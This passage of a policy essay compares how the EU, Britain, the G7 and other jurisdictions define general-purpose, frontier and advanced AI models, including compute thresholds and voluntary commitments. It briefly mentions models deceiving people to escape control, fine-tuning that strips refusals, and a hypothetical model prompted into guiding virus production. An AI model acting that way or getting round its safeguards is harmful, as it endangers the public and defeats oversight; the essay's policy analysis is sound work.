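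The counting rules make such a model more plausible. Providers must count the compute used to generate private synthetic data, even data they discard, but they may leave out the compute used to train a "parent" model from which a smaller one learns through distillation. A provider can therefore give a small model much of a large one's ability while reporting only a fraction of the computation behind it. The guidelines also allow an error of 30% either way, so a provider could in good faith report 8 × 10^24 FLOP for a run that took 1.04 × 10^25.

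### Changing the number

Recital 111 calls this an initial threshold and foresees adjustments. Under Article 51, the Commission "shall" amend the thresholds by delegated act when they need updating to reflect the state of the art. The Commission can adopt a delegated act without reopening the whole law, although the Parliament or the Council can block it. The guidelines describe this as a power, but the Commission's FAQ says it "must" adjust the threshold when necessary. In practice the difference is small, since the Commission decides when a change is necessary.

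By July 2025, France and Germany were pressing for a higher threshold to spare local firms, according to *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* by the MLex journalist Bertuzzi (2025). Both governments had resisted binding rules for foundation models in 2023, and they were now trying to reduce the number of models under the strictest rules. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, who has often warned of severe risks from AI, also supported revising the figure, so industrial interest was not the only motive.

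In April 2026 the Commission had still not committed itself. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that tens of models would probably pass 10^25 FLOP within months. The largest training runs are probably already above 10^26, so a model just over 10^25 is no longer clearly among the most advanced. The EU amended the AI Act in 2026, mostly to deal with delays in applying it, but the consolidated text of 27 July 2026 still has 10^25 in Article 51.

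Whether the threshold should rise or fall is less clear than the French and German position suggests. Article 51 mentions better algorithms and more efficient hardware as reasons to amend it. Better algorithms let developers reach a given ability with less compute, so the threshold should fall if the aim is to catch every model as capable as the leading models of 2023. If the aim is to catch the models closest to today's best, it should probably rise, because the leading models now use much more compute. The definition of high-impact capabilities supports raising it. The European Commission has likewise explained systemic risks as risks from the most advanced models "at any given point in time", or from others with an equivalent impact.

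### How much generality is enough

The European Commission acknowledges in its guidelines that Article 3(63) sets no specific criteria by which a company could tell whether its own model is general-purpose or ordinary. The Commission considered listing the tasks that a general-purpose model must be able to do, but rejected this as unfeasible and chose an "indicative criterion" instead. A model is probably general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can either generate text or speech or turn text into images or video.

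The figure of 10^23 FLOP comes from another recital, under which models with at least a billion parameters, trained on a large amount of data, should count as general. By the usual rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter for each token (a word or piece of a word), so a model with a billion parameters would reach 10^23 FLOP after about 17 trillion tokens. The Commission had proposed a lower figure during its consultation. It raised the figure after concluding that its examples below 10^23 were research models from universities and non-profit groups, which it did not think the Act should cover.

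The Commission emphasises language because, in its view, models can use it to store knowledge, reason and communicate, and no other kind of output gives them such a wide range of abilities. Image and video generators qualify because they can produce almost any picture, although their range is typically narrower, according to the guidelines.

Neither part of the criterion is conclusive. The guidelines describe a model trained with 10^24 FLOP only to transcribe speech. It produces text and exceeds the compute threshold tenfold, but it is not general-purpose because it does only one job. Chess and weather models trained with the same amount of compute are not general-purpose either. A model trained with less than 10^23 FLOP can still be general-purpose if it is unusually versatile. The threshold will settle the matter for most companies, but a company near it must still judge what "competently"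 and "a wide range" mean.

A company that modifies somebody else's model, for example by fine-tuning it, becomes the provider of a new model only if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The indicative test is whether the modification used more than a third of the compute that trained the original, which for Plover would be about 7.3 × 10^24 FLOP. If the company can neither find out nor estimate the original figure, the threshold is a third of 10^25 FLOP for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10^23 FLOP for any other general-purpose model. The Commission made the threshold proportional to the original compute because training on the same amount of new data takes more compute for a large model than for a small one.

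The Commission expects few modifications to cross that line at present. A firm that crosses it has to document only its own changes and new data, unless the original model had systemic risk. In that case the modified model is presumed to have systemic risk too, and the firm takes on the heavier duties. The test is a weak guide to danger, since a short round of fine-tuning can remove a model's refusals of harmful requests using a tiny fraction of the compute that trained it. The guidelines leave some room to deal with this because the one-third figure is only indicative.

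### Whether "general-purpose" is the better word

Gupta and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, argue briefly for the EU's vocabulary. They note that "foundation" and "frontier" are terms of art whose meanings shift and are disputed, so a term based on what a model is useful for, such as "general purpose", might suit regulation better.

The AI Act's history supports them to a degree. The Parliament's definition depended on training with broad data at scale, so a new training method could have made it obsolete. Article 3(63) would still apply after such a change because it depends on what the model can do. It also keeps the most useful part of Stanford's idea, that other products are built on the model, without the "foundation" metaphor, which people could mistake for praise. The term "general-purpose" also makes sense to people who know nothing about machine learning.

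The meaning of "general-purpose" still depends on whether "system" or "model" follows it. In the Council's draft, "general purpose" described systems, and the final Act defines both a "general-purpose AI system" and a "general-purpose AI model". In its 2025 revision, Berkeley's *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* replaced most instances of "general purpose AI systems" with "GPAI/foundation models" to make clear that it meant the upstream product.

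Gupta and colleagues include "general purpose" among the terms that policymakers define inconsistently. In their comparison of policy documents, the EU's threshold is 10^25 FLOP and an American proposal's is 10^26. This overstates the conflict, because the EU's threshold applies only to general-purpose models with systemic risk, not to all general-purpose models. But their broader complaint, that nobody specifies how much data counts as "large", also applies to Article 3(63). The article sets no lower limit, and the Commission had to supply one in non-binding guidelines a year after the law was published. That limit is based mostly on compute, which the Commission calls an imperfect proxy for generality.

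The missing lower limit matters less than it seems, because the basic duties are fairly light. If a borderline model falls inside the category, its developer has to write some documentation and a copyright policy. Those duties also make sense for versatile models, since a company building a product on one needs to know what the model can and cannot do.

A more serious problem is that the term does not indicate how dangerous a model is. Gupta and colleagues compare two models that pick out objects in images, a task with uses from assessing damaged buildings to choosing military targets. UniLSeg, with 170 million parameters, scored 81.7 on a standard test, while Google's PaliGemma, a broader model with 3 billion parameters, scored 73.4. The test measures only accuracy, so it does not show that UniLSeg is more dangerous. But a small specialised model can evidently beat a larger, more general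 one at a sensitive task, and a rule for general-purpose models would not cover it.

Annex XIII contains the same gap. It lists biological sequences among the types of input and output the Commission should consider, presumably because a model that can design them might help someone make a pathogen. But Article 51 applies only to general-purpose models. The Commission could take into account a chatbot's ability to design proteins, but a model that did nothing else, even if it did so better than any chatbot, would probably be too narrow to count as general-purpose, whatever its training compute. Other parts of the AI Act might apply to a product built on that model, depending on the product's purpose, which is how the Commission planned in 2021 to regulate all AI.

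## How "frontier AI" became the British government's term in 2023

In September 2023, while EU negotiators were still arguing about "foundation models", the British government replaced that term with "frontier AI" in the name of its new AI taskforce. It used the new term for a research team, an international summit and a set of promises by companies. Britain was not drafting an AI statute, so nobody had to prove in court whether a particular model was at the frontier.

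### From an adjective to a class of models

"Frontier AI" at first meant little more than "cutting-edge AI" and carried no particular suggestion of danger. "Frontier" has long been an ordinary adjective for the newest research. In Making Science Public's *Frontier AI* (2023), the linguist Brigitte Nerlich cites a dictionary example from 1955 that places guided missiles at the frontier of technology. She found "frontier AI" in news reports from 2018, several of them Chinese. China Daily reported that China's science minister wanted to train researchers to tackle "frontier AI-related science issues", and CIO Magazine credited China with leading "frontier AI research such as deep learning". The earliest academic articles she found date from 2019 and were also by Chinese researchers. One of them counted expert systems, a technique popular in the 1980s, among the frontier technologies useful in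 finance.

"Frontier" acquired a narrower meaning in 2023. In May, "Model evaluation for extreme risks", a paper led by Toby Shevlane of Google DeepMind, defined frontier models as those that are close to or above the average ability of the most capable existing models and that differ from other models in scale, design or mix of abilities.

In July, *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) defined frontier AI models as highly capable foundation models whose abilities could be dangerous enough to "pose severe risks to public safety". Such a model might, for example, carry out cyberattacks of unprecedented power, deceive people to escape their control, or enable a non-expert to make a biological or chemical weapon. The paper avoids the term "general-purpose AI" because it already had a meaning in the EU's draft law.

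The word "could" matters in this definition because many of the safeguards that Anderljung and colleagues proposed, such as risk assessments before release, have to begin before anyone knows what a model can do. They did not think any model in use in 2023 had such dangerous abilities, but they advised regulators to assume the next generation might.

"Frontier AI Regulation" excludes narrow models from its definition, however dangerous they are. It cites an experiment in which researchers set a drug-discovery system to look for toxic molecules, and the system identified more than 40,000 candidates, including known chemical weapons. The paper would leave such a system to more targeted laws. People who build a system to find toxic molecules can foresee the harm, so it is easier to hold them liable.

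Anderljung and colleagues argue for treating frontier models separately mainly because a chatbot's developer may not foresee the harm it could do. Scaling laws predict a language model's overall error rate but not its particular abilities, some of which, such as unscrambling words or answering questions in Farsi, have appeared suddenly. Users then discover more, as when they found that language models solve problems better when told to think step by step. Anderljung and colleagues call this the unexpected capabilities problem.

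Some researchers think the sudden jumps in models' abilities are an illusion created by the scoring. If an exam gives no marks for a nearly correct answer, a steadily improving student may appear to improve suddenly. Anderljung and colleagues reply that all-or-nothing results are often the ones that matter, such as whether a self-driving car crashes. They add that nobody knows in advance which smoother measure will predict the result.

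Surprises are also harder to deal with because users keep finding ways around a released model's safeguards and because models spread quickly. Meta gave approved researchers access to its LLaMA model in February 2023, and within a week people had posted copies on several websites. A rule that applied only to hospitals or power stations using AI would not cover a criminal who had a copy.

Later in July, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft founded an industry body called the Frontier Model Forum. Google's announcement, *Frontier Model Forum*, defines frontier models without reference to danger, as large-scale models that can perform a wide variety of tasks and "exceed the capabilities currently present in the most advanced existing models".

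Read literally, the Forum's definition excludes even the best model in the world once it has been released, because that model is then one of the most advanced existing models and cannot exceed its own capabilities. The definition works only if one compares each new model with earlier ones. The Forum presumably meant this, since it restricted membership to organisations that develop and deploy frontier models.

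### The taskforce, Bletchley and Seoul

In April 2023 the Prime Minister, Rishi Sunak, announced £100 million for a Foundation Model Taskforce. In June the government appointed the technology investor Ian Hogarth to lead it and described its purpose as the safe development of foundation models "while seizing the extraordinary opportunities they present". At that stage the taskforce was meant to promote the technology as well as examine its risks.

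Hogarth announced the new name on 7 September in the first progress report of the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023). He said the reason was the risks from more capable models. A model better at writing software could increase cybersecurity threats, and one better at modelling biology could increase the threat from biological weapons. In the UK Parliament's *UK Artificial Intelligence Policy Update* (2023), the minister for AI, Viscount Camrose, said the name acknowledged the taskforce's role in evaluating systems that could threaten "public safety and global security".

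That last phrase came from the research literature. In July, the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute where Anderljung worked, had published a summary of *Frontier AI Regulation* that slightly reworded the paper's definition of frontier models. On the day of the renaming, the technology news site UKTN (2023) reported the government's definition, which matched the summary's word for word.

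The new name suited the taskforce's staff and purpose. Hogarth wrote that when he arrived in June, his department employed one researcher with frontier AI experience. Eleven weeks later, its team had more than 50 years of such experience combined, some of it gained at DeepMind and Microsoft. The taskforce's advisers included the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, the deputy national security adviser and the director of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. The research team's main task was to test models for dangerous abilities, so that AI companies were not "marking their own homework".

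Other parts of the British state continued to use "foundation model". The Competition and Markets Authority published its initial review of AI foundation models the day before Camrose's statement. Stanford's term suits a competition regulator because it draws attention to which companies depend on whose models. A team looking for new dangers is more interested in the most capable models.

By the end of October the UK government had changed its definition of frontier AI. Its *AI Safety Summit* (2023), an introduction to the meeting it was about to host at Bletchley Park, defined the term as highly capable general-purpose models that can handle many kinds of task and "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models". A model no longer had to be potentially dangerous to meet the definition, although potential danger was the reason for discussing these models.

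The change brought existing products into the category. In a discussion paper for the summit, the UK government gave the models underlying ChatGPT, Claude and Bard as the main examples of frontier AI. Under its September definition, they would have counted only if they might already have been able to threaten public safety. These models differed in capability, so the government cannot have meant "match" very strictly.

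At the summit, 28 countries and the European Union, including the United States and China, agreed on a wider definition. *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) applies the word "frontier" to general-purpose models and also to "relevant specific narrow AI" that could cause harm, provided that its capabilities match or exceed those of "today's most advanced models". That could include a leading system for finding poisons, which Anderljung and colleagues had left out. The declaration doesn't make clear whether such a system would have to match the best of all AI models, most of which are not designed to find poisons, or only the best in its own field.

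The taskforce's new name lasted only eight weeks. On 2 November, Michelle Donelan, then the technology secretary, told a House of Lords committee that the taskforce was becoming the AI Safety Institute (Donelan, 2023, *UK Frontier AI Taskforce Update*). She called the institute the first state-backed organisation focused on "advanced AI safety" for the public interest. In February 2025 the government renamed it the AI Security Institute.

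"Frontier AI" lasted longer as the name of a class of models. In May 2024 the British and South Korean governments announced that 16 companies had signed voluntary commitments at a second summit, in Seoul. The text, which the policy database AGORA reproduces as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), repeats most of the Bletchley definition but adds "systems" to "models" and drops the word "today's". Dropping "today's" is useful because someone reading the Bletchley definition in 2026 could take "today" to mean November 2023, which would make nearly every large model since then a frontier model. The Seoul version more clearly compares a model with the best models at the time of reading.

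In the Seoul commitments, the companies promised to publish safety frameworks and set thresholds at which severe risks would become intolerable. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. Whether the commitments cover a model therefore depends on its ability relative to other models, while what a company must do about it depends on the danger it poses.

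The commitments apply only to frontier models and systems. The signatories included Samsung and IBM, whose models few people ranked with the best in 2024. On a strict reading, such companies had promised little about the models they sold, though the commitments would apply if their models caught up.

Other writers then adopted the Seoul wording. Schuett uses it, and so does *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024), even though a year earlier Anderljung had led the paper that defined frontier models by danger.

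### One model under three definitions

Suppose a developer releases a hypothetical model called Curlew in 2028. On release it is slightly better than every existing model at a wide range of tasks, and months of testing have found no dangerous abilities. Three months later a rival releases an equally good model. By 2030 thirty models are better than Curlew, but a user has found a way to prompt it into guiding an untrained person through producing a deadly virus.

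| A frontier model is one that | Used by | On release | Three months later | In 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| could seriously endanger public safety | Anderljung and colleagues; Britain in September 2023 | Arguable | Arguable | Yes |
| exceeds the best existing models | Frontier Model Forum | Yes | No | No |
| matches or exceeds the best models | Britain from October 2023; Seoul signatories | Yes | Yes | No |

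The danger-based definition is hard to apply in 2028 because whether a model meets it depends on how much one trusts the tests. Anderljung and colleagues would initially treat a new leading model as possibly dangerous. After months of reassuring test results, Curlew's developer could argue that there was no longer a good reason to suspect the model was dangerous, and a cautious regulator could reply that tests often miss dangers.

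The two definitions based on relative ability are easier to apply in 2028, since the developer only has to compare Curlew with its rivals. But both exclude Curlew in 2030, which is the wrong result if the purpose is to protect the public. Nobody discovers the reason to worry about Curlew until after it has left the category, when the Seoul commitments no longer require its developer to do anything. The same prompt might also work on the thirty better models, but even if all of them had effective safeguards, people could still use Curlew to make the virus.

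### What binding law would need

In Appendix A of *Frontier AI Regulation*, Anderljung and colleagues call frontier AI "a dynamic category" and write that any binding rules would require a much more precise definition than theirs.

A model stops counting as frontier AI under the Seoul definition when its rivals overtake it. Under the danger-based definition, it stops counting when society gets better at defending itself, for instance because hospitals can quickly treat a disease the model could help someone spread, or when researchers learn that a risk was smaller than they had thought. Better algorithms bring more models into the danger-based category, because they reduce the compute needed to build a dangerous model.

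Anderljung and colleagues also wanted developers to know before training whether a model would be covered. They knew of no rigorous way to predict whether it would have dangerous abilities, so they considered several substitutes.

An expert regulator could keep a list of dangerous capabilities and revise it as the technology changed. If the legislature worried that the regulator would keep adding to the list, it could require the regulator to weigh the probability and scale of the harm each time, but those estimates would be difficult and contentious. The list would also not identify which training runs were likely to produce those capabilities.

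Another option is to cover every foundation model trained with more than a certain amount of compute, such as 10^26 FLOP. Anyone who can afford that much compute can probably afford to comply. Anderljung and colleagues suggest that the threshold could fall automatically as algorithms improve, using a formula based on new models' benchmark results, much as American laws adjust dollar amounts for inflation. Someone could take a freely available model just below the threshold and train it further, so Anderljung and colleagues also consider minimal requirements for releasing such models openly.

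The last option starts from models that have been tested and found safe. If the best of these scored 80 on some broad measure of ability, a regulator would cover only planned models that it expected to score more than 80. This threshold would rise as companies showed that more capable models were safe, so the law would cover fewer models. The weakness is that ability has many dimensions, so a model trained with less compute than a safe one, but on better data or with a new algorithm, might have a dangerous ability that the safe model lacked. To rule this out, the regulator would have to obtain and understand sensitive information about how companies train their models.

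None of these options fully satisfied Anderljung and colleagues. They expected any definition to cover too many models, so they wanted clear exemptions, such as one for every model trained with less than 10^26 FLOP. That much compute would have cost around $100 million or more at the time. A model above 10^26 FLOP would not automatically be a frontier model. California, and the states that copied it, later used the same number to define "frontier model".

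Some of the paper's 24 co-authors would have preferred to define frontier development as work that aims at new and broad capabilities. One test would be whether a model uses more training compute than any system already in use. Regulators could then identify the relevant projects without first assessing their danger. The definitions adopted at Bletchley and Seoul have the same practical advantage.

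### Objections to the word and to the policy

Critics of the term "frontier AI" have objected to the companies behind it, the risks it draws attention to and the frontier metaphor. If an objection would still apply had the British government written "the most capable AI models" in every document instead, it is about the policy rather than the term.

Jack Stilgoe, who studies the governance of new technology and took part in the summit, complained two weeks beforehand that the government had "let the AI industry set the agenda". As evidence, he wrote that OpenAI had coined the term "frontier AI". Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who researches risks from AI, replied that the first proper definition he could find was in *Frontier AI Regulation*, most of whose authors did not work for OpenAI. Nerlich's examples from 2018 also suggest that OpenAI did not coin the phrase, at least in its loose sense.

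Stilgoe was closer to the truth about influence. Seven of the paper's 24 authors listed OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Microsoft as an affiliation, and Shevlane's definition in May came from a paper led by a DeepMind researcher. Another of the 24, Divya Siddarth of the non-profit Collective Intelligence Project, joined the taskforce on secondment in September. The government thus took its vocabulary from a fairly small group in which companies were well represented. But members of that group also proposed government oversight of those companies, including possible licences to release their models, and warned that regulators who depend on companies for expertise may end up favouring them.

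Most of this objection would apply whatever the models were called, because the taskforce needed OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind to give it access to them. Leslie, Ashurst and colleagues make a similar criticism without relying on who coined the term. They ask who defines the agenda of frontier AI, who controls the means of producing it and who benefits. They also contrast the talk of a turning point in history with the results, which were mainly voluntary commitments and non-binding codes. The Seoul commitments, for example, were voluntary.

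Stilgoe also thought the risks under discussion were "mostly imaginary". Noel Sharkey, a professor of AI and robotics, argued that looking for risks that might never exist distracts from systems already used in policing, courts and job interviews, many of which are inaccurate and prejudiced. The summit deliberately left such matters out. The UK government's introduction to the summit lists misuse and loss of control as its two main subjects and leaves bias, misinformation and mass automation to domestic policy and to other international bodies.

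This objection applies to the term itself under the September 2023 definition, but not under the October one. In September the British government defined frontier models by their potential to threaten public safety, so anyone who used the term was already talking about catastrophic risks. The October definition mentions only ability, so a government could use it for rules about bias in the most capable models. Discussing bioweapons and loss of control instead was a policy choice. On whether the risks were imaginary, Anderljung and colleagues agreed that no model at the time appeared to have the abilities they feared. Models have since found many real flaws in software, so the group's worry about cyberattacks, at least, is no longer merely speculative.

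Defenders of the term point out that it keeps the heaviest duties off most developers. A rule for all foundation models might cover a university group or a small company working with modest models, but a rule for frontier models would not. CFG, a European think tank, defended the summit's focus by arguing that frontier AI has unusual qualities, but added that policymakers should not neglect older kinds of system. *What term to use for AI in different policy contexts?* similarly recommends "frontier AI" for work on the most advanced models at a given time and warns that AI governance should not be only about those models.

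The unexpected capabilities problem is a better argument for the word "frontier". Once models have been in use for a year, millions of people have explored what models of that ability can do, but nobody has done so for a model that is better than all of them. "Frontier" conveys that ignorance in a way that "general-purpose" and "foundation" do not. This also gives some reason for the Forum's requirement that a frontier model exceed existing ones, and for Shevlane's requirement that it differ from them. But that ignorance does not end when a rival overtakes the model, as the discovery about Curlew in 2030 illustrates.

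Dropping the word "frontier" would resolve only one criticism of the term, the objection to its metaphor. The security specialist Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders made that objection in *How the "Frontier" Became the Slogan of Uncontrolled AI*, published on Schneier on Security in February 2024. In 1893 the historian Frederick Jackson Turner described the Western frontier as the source of American self-reliance and democracy. Historians in the 1980s replied that settlers had used it as an excuse to take land and subjugate the people who lived there. Schneier and Sanders argue that treating AI as a frontier similarly gives companies an excuse to break rules and leave others to bear the consequences.

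Their main comparison is with the California gold rush, when miners trespassed on public land yet were allowed to stake private claims to what they found. They argue that AI companies have likewise trained models on copyrighted material with an untested legal justification, hoping the law would not keep up. They also cite the Kenyan workers whom OpenAI paid little more than a dollar an hour to review violent and abusive text.

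These are serious complaints about what companies did, but the essay offers an analogy rather than evidence that the word made them do it. Schneier and Sanders mention Uber and Airbnb, which did not need the phrase "frontier AI" to exploit loopholes in local laws or ignore those laws. The people who brought the term into policy in 2023 also used it to argue for more rules. Nerlich compares the word to the drawing that can look like either a duck or a rabbit, because the word can suggest both pioneering work and possible catastrophe.

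Frontoni and Epasto (2025), in *AI as the "final frontier"?*, object to a different implication, that AI is moving into empty space. Using examples from healthcare, recruitment and criminal justice, they argue that AI always operates where laws, institutions and people already exist. They see the EU's AI Act as a move away from stories of conquest and towards regulation and accountability. They discuss the "final frontier" as an image of AI in general, not the class of models defined at Bletchley, but their objection also applies to "frontier AI". The term can suggest that no law yet applies to the newest models, although data protection and criminal law, for example, already do.

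Helfrich (2024) argues in *The harms of terminology* that people should reject the term "frontier AI" altogether. Schuett and colleagues note her criticism but keep using the term. A legislature that agreed with Helfrich could easily replace it, since the Seoul definition would cover exactly the same models if it defined "most capable AI" instead. The legislature would still have to decide how close to the best a model must be, and for how long.

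## "Advanced AI" in international texts

At the end of October 2023 the G7, a group of seven large democracies whose meetings the European Union also attends, agreed on voluntary guidance for organisations developing "advanced AI systems". A few days later the same governments signed the Bletchley Declaration, which used "frontier" for much the same models. "Advanced AI" is the less precise term, but international documents still often use it, usually without defining it.

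### What the Hiroshima code defines

The G7 launched the Hiroshima AI Process while Japan held the chair. The main text from that process is the *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems*. The Code is for developers of the most advanced AI, "including the most advanced foundation models and generative AI systems", which its opening sentence shortens to "advanced AI systems". The Code does not define the term further.

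The Code sets no compute threshold, test or list of abilities, and it doesn't specify how close to the best a system must be. It also doesn't define "foundation model" or "generative AI". The word "including" allows for other kinds of system, so a leading AI system for drug discovery might qualify.

The abbreviation also drops the word "most". The Code's third action calls for transparency reports on "all new significant releases of advanced AI systems". Read alone, that phrase could reasonably be taken to cover any good chatbot. *Documents of Achievement*, a summary on the website of Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, omits "most" altogether and describes advanced AI systems as "including foundational models and generative AI", which would make even BERT count as advanced AI in 2026.

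The G7 was much more specific about what organisations should do. The Code lists eleven actions, such as testing systems before release, protecting them from theft and marking AI-generated content. It also names risks to look for, from help with biological weapons to bias and breaches of privacy. These details don't settle which systems the G7 had in mind, because some, such as testing whether a model can copy itself, make sense mainly for the most capable models, while others, such as protecting personal data, make sense for any company with an AI product.

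The Code does not explain the choice of name, but G7 members' policies at the time suggest a reason. The EU was still arguing over "foundation models", Britain had just adopted "frontier AI", and the United States was about to issue an executive order with its own definition. Habuka and Socol de la Osa write in *Enhancements and next steps for the G7 Hiroshima AI Process* that the Code aligns closely with existing policies across the G7. That was probably easier to achieve with a name that no member had yet defined in law. The Code also lets each jurisdiction carry out the actions in its own way and is meant as guidance until governments develop more detailed rules, so the negotiators could leave the definition to whoever wrote those rules.

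### Who answers to the name

In the summer of 2024, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body that runs the Code's reporting scheme, tested a draft questionnaire on 20 organisations, including large technology companies, start-ups, universities and firms that audit AI. Nine of them asked for explanations of ambiguous terms, according to the OECD's *Towards a Hiroshima Artificial Intelligence Process Code of Conduct Reporting Framework* (2024), which gives "advanced AI systems" as its first example of such a term.

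Despite the ambiguity, 19 organisations submitted reports between February and April 2025. The OECD's *Shaping trustworthy AI* describes them as a mixture of large technology firms and smaller advisory or research institutions. The code was written for developers of the most advanced systems, but in May 2026 the OECD (2026) launched a simpler version of the reporting scheme for small and medium-sized firms. This version extends the scheme "beyond large model developers" to companies that deploy AI, including those that only use other companies' models.

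Under the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, officials check that an organisation is based in an eligible jurisdiction, has answered every question and has supplied working links. They do not verify the answers, and none of these checks concerns how capable the organisation's AI is.

If the aim is to spread good habits, the Code's broad scope does little harm, since a small firm that wrongly thinks the Code applies to it loses only some time. But it makes the Code's success hard to measure. The first round produced 25 reports, according to the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*, but nobody can work out what share of advanced AI developers that represents without first deciding which organizations count as advanced AI developers.

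### The International AI Safety Report

The governments at Bletchley also commissioned a scientific report on the safety of advanced AI, with Yoshua Bengio as chair. The interim *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio, 2024) covers only general-purpose AI, meaning AI that can perform, or that developers can adapt to perform, a wide variety of tasks.

| Edition | "Advanced AI" in the title | What it covers |
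|---|---|---|
| May 2024 (interim) | Main title | General-purpose AI at least as capable as the best of the day, such as GPT-4 Turbo, Claude 3 and Gemini Ultra |
| January 2025 | Subtitle only | The same, with GPT-4o, AlphaFold 3 and Gemini 1.5 Pro as examples, and explicitly including more capable future systems |
| February 2026 | No | The most capable general-purpose AI, and only the "emerging risks" at the frontier of its capabilities |

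The interim edition gives three reasons for the restriction: the writers had little time, general-purpose AI had progressed fastest, and researchers had studied its risks less. The first full edition, *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025), keeps the second and third. All three are reasons to leave out narrow AI, such as software that only screens job applicants, but they do not explain why the writers preferred "general-purpose" to "frontier" or "foundation". The politicians who introduced the 2025 edition were less consistent in their terms. The French and British ministers used "advanced AI" and "frontier AI" within a few sentences of each other.

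Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) narrowed the report's scope again in the 2026 edition, leaving out bias, environmental effects, privacy and copyright as separate subjects. They wanted to focus on the area with the most uncertainty and to complement the work of a new United Nations scientific panel. "Frontier" was thus used to select which risks of general-purpose AI to cover, while "advanced AI" remained mainly in descriptions of the report's purpose.

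"General-purpose AI" is more precise than "advanced AI", but its meaning still varies between documents. AlphaFold 3 predicts the structures of proteins and other biological molecules. The Safety Report counts it as general-purpose because a model can qualify by performing a wide variety of tasks within one field. Bengio and colleagues explain that researchers can adapt such models to predict how proteins interact or to find where a drug would bind. A model limited to that work would probably be too narrow to count as general-purpose under the European Commission's guidelines.

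The 2025 edition also shows how quickly "the most advanced" can change. Writing finished on 5 December 2024. Before the report came out in January, OpenAI announced o3, which did much better than any earlier model on several of the hardest tests, and Bengio added a two-page note about it. Read literally, the edition's scope then excluded GPT-4o, one of its own examples. A note was enough for a scientific report, but if a law had used the same wording, OpenAI could have argued that its duties for GPT-4o lapsed when it announced o3.

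### How twenty jurisdictions define the models

*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, from August 2026, finds that most of the governments it studied do not become more precise when they write their own rules. It covers the EU and 19 other jurisdictions, including Britain, Brazil, India, Japan and Kenya, none of which is home to a developer of frontier models. In June and July 2026 five researchers searched official sources for laws, guidance, strategies and bills, and recorded where they found nothing. They asked outside experts to check the results for each jurisdiction. They chose the sample deliberately and left out defence, so the results don't represent the whole world or all of AI policy.

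The researchers compared legal definitions against six characteristics of general-purpose AI:

1. large scale, measured in parameters or training compute
2. the ability to perform a variety of tasks
3. training on vast amounts of unlabelled data
4. use as a foundation for other AI systems
5. advanced performance
6. potentially high impact because of the model's reach and risks

In this scheme, frontier AI is the part of general-purpose AI that has the fifth characteristic, performance at or near the state of the art, so "advanced" and "frontier" refer to the same models. To decide which countries host a frontier developer, however, the researchers needed a number, and they used California's fixed threshold of 10^26 FLOP. This affected how they classified France and Canada, whose developers Mistral and Cohere fall below the threshold on estimated compute.

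Seventeen of the twenty jurisdictions have at least one definition of general-purpose AI or a recognised part of it, such as generative AI. The exceptions are Peru, South Africa and Switzerland. Of the 101 documents examined, 42 contain a total of 52 definitions. The most common characteristic, in 22 definitions, is training on vast unlabelled data. More than two thirds of the definitions do not mention the ability to do a variety of tasks, and 18 have none of the six characteristics because they define generative AI by the content it produces. Only the EU, Britain, Japan, Kenya and South Korea have a definition that refers to advanced performance.

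In fifteen of the seventeen jurisdictions, whether a definition covers a model depends on a written description, the kind of content the model produces, or both. Only the EU and South Korea also use a capability threshold and let officials designate models. The EU is the only jurisdiction whose definitions include all six characteristics, but the researchers admit this is partly circular because they built their list partly from the AI Act.

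Of the 20 binding laws and regulations in the sample, 15 impose obligations without defining the class of models, while nearly half of the non-binding documents define it. The researchers conclude that governments are most precise in the documents where precision matters least. The warning is fair but somewhat overstated. The sample includes criminal and electoral laws, and its prohibitions target what people do with AI nearly four times as often as what a system can do. A court can apply a ban on faking a candidate's voice without knowing whether the software was general-purpose. The missing definition matters when the law places a duty on the developer of a certain class of model.

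### For and against the loose name

*What term to use for AI in different policy contexts?*, a 2023 post on the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, compares six terms for AI that people could use when discussing extreme risks with policymakers. It recommends "advanced AI" as a default because the term is neutral and free of jargon. "Superintelligence" sounds like science fiction to many people, while "frontier" reminded one person of American colonial expansion and may make the speaker seem sympathetic to industry. But American politicians have used the frontier metaphor for popular programmes, from Kennedy's "New Frontier" to the proposed Endless Frontier Act.

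One expert quoted in the post argues that terms such as "artificial general intelligence" suggest a threshold at which the danger suddenly becomes catastrophic, whereas "increasingly advanced AI" allows for risks that grow gradually. The lack of a threshold is an advantage in a speech or declaration but a problem in a statute, which has to specify when a legal duty begins.

The name "advanced AI" also adapts to new technology, an advantage it shares with "frontier AI" as defined in Seoul. The Hiroshima Code needed no amendment to cover the best models of 2026, and it would still apply if developers abandoned today's methods. Governments can agree quickly on other names too. The countries at Bletchley, including China, accepted "frontier" with at least a rough definition. Agreement on the Hiroshima and Bletchley texts was easy, probably because neither was binding.

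The main argument against "advanced AI" is that nobody can tell who it binds. The EA Forum post asks what percentage of existing systems count as advanced, and what percentage will in a few years. Even the post's expert commenters disagree about whether the term covers any existing system, and the two definitions in *Concepts in advanced AI governance* differ on the same point. As a result, some specialists considered GPT-4 advanced AI in 2023 and others did not.

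### When vagueness is acceptable

A vague name does little harm in a voluntary declaration because signatories decide for themselves whether it applies to them. It also does little harm in a title, as with the Safety Report, if the text then specifies the subject. It causes problems when someone else can decide that the name applies and impose a penalty.

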